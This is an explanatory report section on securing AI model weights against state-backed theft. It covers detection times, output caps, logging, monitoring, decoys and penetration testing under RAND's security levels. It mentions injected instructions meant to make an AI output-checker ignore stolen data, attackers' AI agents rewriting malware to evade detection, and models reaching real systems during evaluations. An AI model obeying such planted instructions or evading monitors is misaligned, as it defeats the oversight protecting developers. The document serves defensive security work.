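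Suspicion has already harmed scientists in the United States. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that critics said singled out researchers of Chinese descent. In a survey of about 1,300 such researchers, *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers in the country. Researchers who feel unsafe may be less willing to tell a security team that someone has threatened a relative.

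A developer can reduce the problem by basing the rules on access and destination, never on nationality or ancestry, and by applying them to executives too. It can also provide loan devices without asking for a justification and count the extra preparation as working time. But if the strict procedure applies only to some destinations, people with family there will still bear most of the burden. Using the same procedure for every foreign trip is fairer and protects against states that intercept travellers in third countries.

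The best reply to the objection is to design the system so that no single person's device is enough to reach the weights. An intruder with full control of a researcher's laptop should still need other people's approval and face an output cap. With those controls, a developer can let staff visit their families without treating each visit as an emergency, and an employee under pressure can truthfully say they cannot hand over the weights.

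That answer may not be enough, because a state may not believe the employee or may ask for something they can provide, such as a training method or a colleague's habits. The design also fails if an intruder can compromise several approvers on the same trip, so their approval rights have to stop when the trip begins.

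## Detecting an intrusion before the weights leave

Approval rules and output caps hold back an intruder who controls a researcher's laptop, but the intruder can keep trying. Defenders have to notice the break-in and cut the connection before a useful copy of the weights leaves. Intruders often go unnoticed for weeks, and some state groups have stayed hidden for years.

### How long intruders stay hidden

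Mandiant, Google's incident response company, tracks dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before being detected. Across the break-ins it investigated for clients, the median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). For espionage, the median was 122 days.

The 14-day figure is short partly because many criminals tell their victims about the break-in. Victims learned of it this way in 14 percent of all cases and 44 percent of those involving ransomware. A state that wants to use stolen weights in secret has no reason to tell the victim.

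Breakout time, which runs from an intruder's first access to the move onto another system, is much shorter. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, reported that criminals took 29 minutes on average in 2025, down from about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the intruders began copying data out within four minutes of entry. The average leaves out state groups, which may move more slowly. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes criminals as aiming for speed and spies as aiming to stay hidden.

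Both companies sell detection services, and both can count only the intrusions that somebody found. Their dwell-time figures leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the true figure for states is probably longer. The count can also start too late if the victim has deleted its old logs, because investigators then have to start from the earliest surviving trace.

### State intrusions that lasted a year or more

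BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that a suspected Chinese group has planted in US law firms, technology companies and outsourcing firms. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reported that the intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. They put the backdoor on network appliances and on the servers that manage virtual machines. These systems can't run ordinary security software, and security teams often leave them out of their logs. The group moved between systems with real passwords. It never used the same control address for two victims, so a list of known hostile addresses would not have exposed it. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days, according to Mandiant, and in many cases the victims no longer had the logs that might have shown how the group got in.

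One of the group's techniques would also work for stealing weights. In at least two cases, the intruders used the management server to copy whole virtual machines, including ones that stored passwords or ran the identity provider. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside never started. In a log that Yoder and colleagues published, the intruder deleted the copy 28 minutes after ordering it. A developer that keeps weights on virtual machines therefore has to monitor the system that manages them as well as the machines.

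Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, kept access to some American networks for at least five years, according to CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. It relied on valid accounts and tools already installed on the victims' machines, and it selectively cleared logs. It also extracted login records, apparently to study when people normally worked, and may have avoided using stolen accounts outside those hours.

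However, Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, and it did very little after stealing passwords. It is easier to stay hidden for five years while doing very little than while sending out a large file. The BRICKSTORM group is a closer comparison to weight theft because it stole data, including email and source code.

Salt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign against telecommunications companies, falls between the two. Cisco's Talos reported in February 2025 that in one case the intruders had kept their access for more than three years.

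### Detection against theft time

A developer keeps its weights if

time to detect + time to respond < theft time

The table compares theft times for a 1-terabyte model with the dwell times above. Using dwell time as the time to detect is cautious, because an intruder needs time to reach the weights after getting in. The compressed copy is compressed 16-fold, as in the earlier calculation of theft times.

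| Way out | Copy | Theft time | Dwell times that are shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted link, 10 gigabits a second | Full | 13 minutes | None |
| Unrestricted link, 10 gigabits a second | Compressed | 50 seconds | None |
| 600 GB a year (RAND's 50-account quota) | Compressed | 38 days | The 14-day median |
| 50 GB a year (level 4 cap) | Compressed | 456 days | Both medians, and BRICKSTORM's average by 63 days |
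| 5 GB a year | Compressed | 12.5 years | All, including Volt Typhoon's five years |

The 63-day margin offers less protection than it seems to, because 393 days is an average and some intruders stayed longer. If defenders had a 1 in 393 chance of finding the intruder each day, the chance that the intruder would stay hidden for the 456 days needed to finish the theft would be (1 − 1/393)^456, or 31 percent. Those thefts would succeed even if the developer responded instantly to any intrusion it detected.

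Under a cap of 5 gigabytes a year, the same formula gives about 1 in 100,000. That figure is far too optimistic because some intruders are much harder to find than others, but it shows how much a tighter cap helps. To keep a five-year intrusion from taking all of this model's weights, the cap would have to be below 12.5 gigabytes a year.

Without an output cap, nobody could investigate an alert before the weights were copied. Copying the full weights file takes less than half as long as the average criminal needs to move from the first compromised machine to a second. An automatic rule could act quickly enough, for example by closing the connection after one unexpected gigabyte. But such a rule is a kind of output cap, and if it runs in ordinary software, a state may be able to disable it with a zero-day.

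Detection is still useful without a cap. It may catch an intruder who has not yet reached the weights, and after a theft it can show what the thief took and how. But defenders can't rely on it to stop a transfer that has already begun.

### Logs that an intruder cannot edit

Volt Typhoon cleared logs, and the BRICKSTORM group used scripts to hide how it got in. To prevent this at level 4, RAND wants the enclosure to send its logs through a data diode, a one-way hardware link, to a separate network with no other connections. A typical diode has a light source on the sending side and only a sensor on the receiving side, so an intruder in the enclosure can add entries but cannot read old ones or log in to change them.

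The intruder could still send a log entry that exploits a flaw in the logging software, as attackers did with Log4Shell. They would have to do it without seeing whether it worked, because no reply can come back through the diode. Simple logging software and storage that cannot overwrite old entries reduce this risk.

An intruder who controls a server can stop its logs or make it send false ones. The developer can number every entry and have each machine send a regular signal, so that a gap sets off an alarm. Mandiant likewise recommends an alert whenever logs stop unexpectedly. False entries are harder to deal with. The best check on them is the simple hardware at the enclosure's boundary, which counts the data without relying on the server's reports.

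A strict cap on outbound data makes thorough logging practical. At 50 gigabytes a year, everything that leaves the enclosure in five years fits on a 250-gigabyte disk. The developer can therefore keep a complete copy of the output instead of a summary, and search it again when it learns about a new attack technique. The disk needs the same protection as the weights, because it could contain stolen pieces of them.

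### Matching every message to a known use

Most security software looks for signs of known attacks, which helps little against a group that changes its malware and addresses for each victim. RAND's level 4 instead requires every communication with the enclosure to match one of a small set of well-understood uses, and anything else raises an alert. Once the security team understands the new traffic, they either add it to the set or treat it as a breach. The State Department caught Storm-0558 with a rule of this kind.

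RAND's level 3 lists some warning signs: rising volumes of data, long connections, more connections than usual, and output that people cannot read. The system has to add these up for each user over many short sessions and for all users together, because a thief may split the work among many fake accounts.

An intruder can imitate a permitted use, for example by hiding data in answers of normal length. A tired analyst may add a strange pattern to the set of permitted uses to stop the alerts, so changes to the set should need approval from two people, like changes to the code.

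RAND doubts that a company could match all its traffic this way, and AI agents have made matching harder. CrowdStrike (2026) found that agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as people do, which makes malicious behaviour harder to spot. The enclosure is a more realistic place to start because it has few legitimate uses.

### Hidden monitors and decoy weights

At level 4, RAND also calls for several monitoring systems hidden from most employees, who can't access the systems' code or any document describing them. A dishonest employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, then doesn't know what to avoid. The developer must also hide these systems from its AI agents, since an agent that can search all the company's code could find them for anyone who asks.

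Intruders look for what their targets know about them, as Midnight Blizzard did in Microsoft's email. A security team that discusses an investigation in ordinary email may therefore be revealing it to the intruders.

A decoy, or honeypot, is a system that no employee has a reason to touch. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server, with an alert if anyone opens it. RAND's level 3 calls for effective decoys, and level 4 for high-quality ones that the team monitors heavily. But RAND reports that many experts think decoys do not work.

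RAND doesn't give those experts' reasons, but some are easy to guess. A state group may study a network for months and would notice that no program ever loads the fake file. It could also copy a small part of the file and test whether the numbers behave like a real model. An intruder who has taken over an authorised researcher's account already knows where the real weights are.

Fake passwords may work better than fake weights. In one BRICKSTORM case, the intruder apparently ran a tool that extracted every password from the company's password store. The intruder would have had difficulty telling a fake password from a real one without trying it, which would have raised the alarm. Decoys of either kind are cheap and cause few false alarms, so they are worth having, but a developer should not count them as one of its four independent layers.

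### A team of about 100

RAND expects a level 4 security team to have at least about 100 people. At least ten should have hands-on experience with capable state hackers, and the team should include people who have worked in attack as well as defence. Level 3 requires only one person with such experience, and a team of two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger. Level 4 keeps the level 3 rules, so a developer with more than 2,000 employees needs more than 100 people in security.

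Keeping one monitoring post staffed day and night takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays and fall ill. Ten experienced people could keep two on duty at all times, but only if they did no other work. In practice, less experienced analysts will see most alerts first, so they need clear rules about what they may do on their own.

### From an alert to a cut connection

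Suppose a developer runs an internal service that answers employees' questions from inside an enclosure, under a cap of 50 gigabytes a year. That is about 95 kilobytes a minute. A response could go like this:

1. At 2:00 on a Sunday morning, the monitoring system raises an alert. The service has sent almost exactly 95 kilobytes a minute for three hours, although its traffic normally all but stops at night.
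2. At 2:05 an analyst opens the saved copy of the output. It should consist of readable text and code, but it looks random.
3. The requests all come from one employee's account. At 2:10 the analyst phones the employee, using a number from a printed list because an intruder may be reading the company's email and chat. The employee was asleep and had left nothing running.
4. At 2:20 the analyst and a colleague agree to act, and one of them physically switches off the service's line.
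5. The team leaves the server running but disconnected, to preserve the evidence in its memory. It searches the saved output for earlier streams like this one.
6. The service returns on clean machines after the team has found out how the intruder got in and looked for other footholds.

By 2:20, about 19 megabytes have left, or 0.03 percent of a compressed copy. Over an unrestricted link, the whole copy would have left in the first minute.

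The analysts in this example did not need an executive's permission for the shutdown. RAND wants a level 4 security team to have what it calls "unreasonable" power to refuse compromises with managers and users. An unnecessary shutdown interrupts service for a few hours, but the developer can never get stolen weights back.

One argument for waiting to cut the connection is that cutting it alerts the intruder. After one victim of the BRICKSTORM backdoor began its investigation, the intruders installed a new copy set to stay silent until a date months later. If the team watches first, it may find every foothold and remove them all at once. A cap on outbound data limits the added loss during this time, since another day of theft adds only 0.2 percent of the compressed copy.

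But the analysts can't be sure they have found the only way out, and an encryption key could leave in less than a second. The better course is to cut the enclosure's connection at once and watch quietly on the company network around it.

### How AI has sped up attackers

In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state campaign in which AI carried out attacks largely on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every type of attacker it investigated has since adopted the method. The cases run from December 2025 to August 2026:

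- A group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware. If they could, the agents rewrote the malware until it passed. Some of it also stopped victims' machines from receiving security updates.
- Criminals went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.
- In another theft, the attackers collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

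Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models and chose the most notable cases. It also could not measure how long the same attacks would have taken without AI. Kutscher is more cautious, writing that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. Most of Anthropic's cases are more recent than the period Kutscher covers.

Some of the acceleration has other causes. In 2022, criminals who specialise in breaking into networks typically took more than eight hours to hand access to a victim over to a second group. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds. Mandiant attributes the drop to closer cooperation, in which the first group installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

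Faster attacks leave less time to catch an intruder before they reach the weights. AI can't help a thief send out more data than a hardware-enforced cap allows, though it might help them compress the weights better. The cap therefore becomes more important as the earlier steps of an attack get faster.

### What AI does for defenders

AI lets defenders examine far more activity than people could. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) says its systems analyse 7 trillion events a day and pick out 14 million leads. Automated tools help sort these leads, and human hunters investigate the most suspicious. CrowdStrike sends customers about 36,000 warnings a year as a result, or roughly 100 a day. It doesn't say how many intrusions this process misses.

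An AI developer has an easier task at the enclosure, where a cap of 50 gigabytes a year allows only 137 megabytes to leave each day, equal to about 45,000 pages of text. The security team could not read that much, but an AI model could read all of it and flag anything that doesn't look like a genuine answer.

An intruder who suspects that a model is checking the output may hide instructions in it telling the model to ignore what it sees. The model should therefore be able to raise alerts but not dismiss them, and a person should look at every alert from the boundary hardware.

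## Testing whether the level has been reached

A developer can install every control on RAND's list and still not know whether the controls would stop a state. A control may have failed since it was installed, or may never have covered the system an intruder uses.

Anthropic had a failure of this kind from May 2025 to April 2026, when its filters that block questions about biological weapons were off for all traffic from the vendors whose staff rate its models' answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* puts this traffic at about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the log of flagged questions, so the log gave no warning. These filters don't protect weights, but a checklist would have counted them as working the whole time.

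A published checklist is even weaker evidence. According to the same commentary, Anthropic's August report lists ten controls for protecting weights, but the public version omits the caveats on six of them and doesn't identify the six. Outsiders therefore can't tell which controls have known limits.

### Starting beside the weights

RAND's level 4 tests are better evidence because the testers try to take something. In some tests, they assume that an intruder has already reached the enclosure. In one of these, software inside the enclosure keeps trying to copy itself to other machines and contact a server on the internet, much as a plumber adds dye to water to find a leak. RAND notes that some people call this blue-dye testing.

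The software should try every connection the enclosure has, including clock synchronisation and the management network, and label each attempt. If a message reaches the outside server, the security team can see from the label which connection is open. If no message arrives, the connections may all be closed, or the software may have crashed. The team should therefore occasionally open a connection on purpose, on a machine without weights, and check that the alarm goes off.

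Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a good argument for testing isolation continually. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment, which had given the models internet access. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, notes that Anthropic discovered the incidents only during a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Software that tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment every few minutes would probably have exposed the mistake on the first day.

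RAND also wants testers to attempt the theft by hand. They start with control of a server inside the enclosure and look for exits that the automated software doesn't try, such as a faulty disk that technicians send away for repair. Practising on a file of random numbers the size of the real weights lets the developer measure how fast data leaves. If the testers get 1 gigabyte a day out through a forgotten management port, a thief could use that port to take a copy of a 1-terabyte model, compressed 16-fold, in about two months, regardless of the official output cap. RAND expects the developer to close each exit the testers find.

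Other researchers should keep attacking the interface itself. They look for permitted requests that leak weights, as the custom loss formula does.

### Breaking in from outside

In a physical test, the team might pose as repair staff, follow an employee through a door, or hide a device to see whether the monthly sweep finds it. Level 4 is supposed to stop even two people working together from reaching the enclosure, so the test should include two employees who have agreed to act as malicious insiders. The testers need written permission and a phone number that guards can call. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two testers whom the state's court system had hired to break into a courthouse.

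Each level has stricter requirements for testing by outside hackers. At level 2, an accredited firm reviews the system. At level 3, an elite team gets substantial funding, the source code, employee credentials and any other access it asks for. Level 4 also requires the team to have a proven record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. People with that background are more likely to try what a state would try, such as recruiting a technician or attacking a supplier first.

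Even an excellent testing team is much smaller than the attacker it imitates. Ten testers working for two months put in 20 person-months, compared with about 1,200 for a standard state operation. The testers also lack a state's stock of zero-days. A developer can partly make up for this by giving them the access a zero-day would have provided, such as full control of a server's operating system.

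Short tests can still find weaknesses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

A test can also miss a system that nobody thought to include. In April 2026, contractors gained access to Mythos Preview through a platform for rating models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Anthropic's previous risk report had not treated these platforms as a risk. Testers should therefore be free to choose their own targets.

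| Test | If the testers succeed | If they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Escape software | A connection is open, and an intruder may already be using it | The connections it tried are closed today |
| Team beside the weights | A thief could work faster than the output cap suggests | This team found no exit in the time it had |
| Research on the interface | Permitted requests can leak weights | Known methods don't work, but someone may invent another |
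| Physical break-in | An intruder can get past the guards or doors without force | The result says little about threats, bribery or an armed raid |
| Outside hackers | At least one complete route to the weights exists | An attacker weaker than a state failed |

Finding one working route to the weights disproves a developer's claim to have reached level 4 until the developer closes that route, while a failed attempt makes the claim only somewhat more likely.

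### What FedRAMP High adds

Level 4 also calls for controls equivalent to FedRAMP High. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing, authorising and monitoring the cloud services its agencies use. High, its strictest level, consists of about 400 controls from NIST's general catalogue. Its main benefit is that it covers routine matters a team focused on the weights might neglect, such as disaster recovery, maintenance records and the user accounts of people who have left.

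FedRAMP High omits most of the requirements specific to protecting model weights. It doesn't cap output as a share of a model's size, limit how many people may copy a model, or require independent layers of defence that could each stop an attack alone. Federal agencies are supposed to use only cloud services that FedRAMP has authorised, yet the hacking group Storm-0558 still read email at the State and Commerce departments.

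RAND doesn't require the certificate. This spares the developer a long process, but it also removes the independent assessor and the continuing reports to the government, which are probably the most valuable parts. A developer that claims equivalence without hiring an assessor is relying on its own judgment of its security.

### Four layers, each tested alone

Each of the four independent layers has to stop an attack on its own, so reviewers test them separately. If one fails, RAND counts the whole system as having failed, even if the other three would have stopped the attack.

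To test a layer alone, the developer hands the testers control of all the others:

- **Login gateway:** they can forge a token for any employee and control the company's network, but must not get into the enclosure.
- **Trusted execution environment (TEE):** they have administrator rights on the server around it, but must come away with only encrypted data.
- **Output cap:** they can run any program next to readable fake weights, but must not get out more than the cap allows.
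- **Guards and doors:** they have valid badges and have switched off the cameras, but must not reach the server.

This is a strict standard, and many useful controls don't meet it. An approval rule, for example, is no obstacle to someone who already controls the server. A layer of defense also helps only if it is on the route the attacker takes.

| Route | Login gateway | TEE | Output cap | Guards and doors |
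|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked laptop on the office network | Helps | Helps | Helps | No help |
| Backdoor in a component inside the enclosure | No help | Helps, unless the component is inside the TEE | Helps | No help |
| Thief at the server | No help | Little help with commercial chips | No help | Helps |

This design has four layers, but no attacker faces all of them, and the thief at the server faces little more than one. A developer that counts layers only for the whole building will overestimate its protection, though RAND doesn't say that every route needs four layers. To guard against the thief, the developer could add AI chips that resist physical attack, or a door system that the guards cannot override.

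### A fault that the layers share

Suppose an attack has to defeat all four layers, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose there is also a 1 percent chance of a fault that defeats every layer at once:

chance of total failure = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0101

A 1 percent chance of a fault shared by all four layers raises the overall risk to about 1 percent, a hundred times what it would be if the layers failed independently. Doubling the number of layers to eight would leave the overall risk at about 1 percent, while cutting the chance of a shared fault to 0.1 percent would reduce the overall risk to 0.11 percent.

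Testing each layer separately cannot reveal faults that layers share. If 29 independent attempts to breach one layer all fail, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in ten such attempts would succeed. Confirming a rate of one in 10,000 for the whole system this way would take about 30,000 attempts, which nobody will pay for. The developer has to look for shared faults by listing who administers each layer, who supplied it, how it gets updates and where its keys are. Anything listed under two layers could disable both. The team can then disable it or take it over in a test and see which protections still work. Anthropic's biological filters and their log would have failed such a test, because one setting controlled both.

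Security keys, signed programs and TEEs all depend on cryptography, sometimes on the same algorithm. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency warned of undisclosed discoveries by AI companies that pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Guards and a deliberately slow cable would still work if an algorithm failed.

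### Whether four layers are still enough

RAND chose four zero-days because software monitoring and modest layering of defenses may stop an attacker with two but not one with 50. In 2024 a zero-day sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so four at the top price would have used the whole $10 million budget of a standard operation, unless the state already owned them.

AI has made zero-days easier to find. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the model could reportedly find them in every major operating system and web browser when a user asked it to. That month Fortune (2026) reported that AI systems were increasingly automating the search for flaws and attacks that chain several together. Automated chaining is the greater danger to a layered defence, because an attacker needs a flaw in each layer to get through.

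Attackers have the method too. CyberScoop cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which one group's AI agents examined the built-in software of network appliances, the kind of device in which the BRICKSTORM group hid. They produced "more than a dozen possible zero day findings in a single month". Some were probably false alarms, but if only a quarter were real, a year of such work would yield about 36. By Google's count, defenders have caught an average of 30 zero-days a year in use by all attackers since 2014. The two figures measure different things, since defenders miss some attacks, but they give an idea of the scale. Anthropic (2026) adds that anyone can download tools such as PentAGI, which automate much of an attack.

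If AI raised each layer's chance of failure from 10 to 30 percent, and the layers failed independently, the chance of four layers all failing would rise from 0.01 to 0.81 percent. Bringing it back to 0.01 percent would take eight layers, the number RAND sets for level 5. But if two of the four layers were simple hardware whose failure rate stayed at 10 percent, the chance of all four failing would be only 0.09 percent.

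Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and a level 4 security team is supposed to include people who can discover important zero-days. This may shorten the life of a state's stockpile of zero-days. In a 2017 study that RAND cites, a zero-day typically lasted five years before an outsider found it. However, defenders have to install each fix on every machine, because an attacker can get in through any one they miss.

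Four layers can therefore still be enough, but probably not if all four are software. At least two should be layers that better bug-finding wouldn't make much easier to break, such as an output cap enforced by simple hardware.

### Where the developers stand

The Financial Times report of December 2026 cited two people familiar with the security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Faisal. Most accounts put both companies "at or just below" level 3, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places them below it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. Reuters could not verify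 the report.

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair criticism, since testers get the design and the code under RAND's own level 3 rules. But a reviewer without access can miss weaknesses as easily as strengths, so the lack of access makes the rating less certain but doesn't show that it is too low.

Anthropic's account is consistent with the rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's protections cover cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but that state attackers with novel chains of zero-days are out of scope. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop such attackers. It expects the problem to grow because it is adding computing power from providers whose security is uneven, and because attackers are improving faster than defences.

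A developer that writes its own standard can also narrow it. In May 2025, about a week before announcing its AI Safety Level 3 protections, Anthropic changed a footnote so that its standard excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models can replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. The company doesn't commit to meeting this standard if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It promises ambitious research on defending against the best-resourced attackers. Google DeepMind also used RAND's levels in its 2025 safety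 framework, which recommended level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

The most concrete recent evidence about OpenAI is a break-in that CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported in September. Three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had used Claude to get in. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, says the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme. Such programmes are good practice, and RAND requires one from level 2 upwards, but a state could assign far more people to an attack.

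### Why the lack of a known theft is weak evidence

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The 2026 incidents don't clearly change this. Anthropic says the contractors who used Mythos Preview did not get its weights, and there is no public sign that Hacktron reached OpenAI's.

This is weak evidence of safety, because a theft by a state could easily stay secret. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a theft has already happened, and that the public would learn of one such theft in five. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 26 percent:

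0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 0.26

States may also have had easier ways to get what they wanted. CyberScoop reports Anthropic's claim that seven Chinese laboratories had been breaking the company's rules since February 2026 by training their own models on Claude's answers. A laboratory that can copy much of a model's ability this way has less reason to try to steal the weights. Anthropic expects stealing weights to become more attractive as it blocks this route, so the past few years may be weak evidence of how well the same defences would work in the next few.
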